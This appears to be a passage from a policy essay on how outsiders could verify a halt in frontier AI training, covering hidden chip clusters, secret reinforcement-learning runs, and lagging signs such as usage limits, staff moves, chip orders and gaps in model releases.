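Better training methods also help a lab that secretly breaks the halt. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. If that rate has held for the four years since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, a lab could now match GPT-4 with about a sixty-fourth of the computing, and a hidden run with as much computing as GPT-4 used would produce a much stronger model.

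RL is the more worrying use of a hidden cluster because a lab could copy its best existing model and continue training it. Outsiders have no good estimate of how much 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP of RL would improve a frontier model in late 2026. The improvement could matter in a close race, so inspectors who allowed 1% of the chips to go unexplained would be accepting a real risk.

A large company would still find it difficult to hide 10,000 chips. They would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and suppliers, accountants and technicians would know about the purchase. The chips would need about 14 megawatts of power, which is too little to make their site stand out from other industrial sites in satellite images. Protecting whistleblowers would therefore probably achieve more than adding another sensor.

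### Signs that appear later

A real halt should also change a lab's behavior in ways that outsiders can see. These indirect signs appear slowly, and each could have a cause other than a halt.

| Sign | When it might appear | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Looser usage limits or lower prices | Days to weeks | New chips, or weaker demand |
| Staff moving to other work | Weeks to a few months | An ordinary reorganisation |
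| Smaller or later chip orders | Three months to a year | Lack of money, power or buildings |
| A gap in model releases | Three months to over a year | Poor test results, or a release hold |

A halt could show up first in usage limits, because it would free up training chips. A lab that had been rationing its best model might suddenly offer more of it. But the lab could equally give the chips to its own researchers, and customers would then notice nothing.

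Outsiders can track staff moves through job advertisements, LinkedIn profiles and gossip. If a lab stopped hiring pretraining engineers and moved its senior ones to security, that would be consistent with either a halt or a delay like Anthropic's, which involved similar moves while other training continued.

Chip orders would respond slowly to a halt because labs place them many months ahead and can't easily cancel them. A lab that expected to restart after 100 days would have no reason to try to cancel. Lower orders would be a better sign of a halt that the lab expected to last a year or more, and outsiders might first learn of them from a chip maker's quarterly results.

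A gap in releases would be the easiest sign for the public to see and to misread. Releases can trail training by months. When METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models in November, one had finished training in July and another dated from 2022. A lab with finished models in reserve could halt all training on 1 January and release one model in February and another in April. Customers would see no gap until the summer, well after a 100-day halt had ended.
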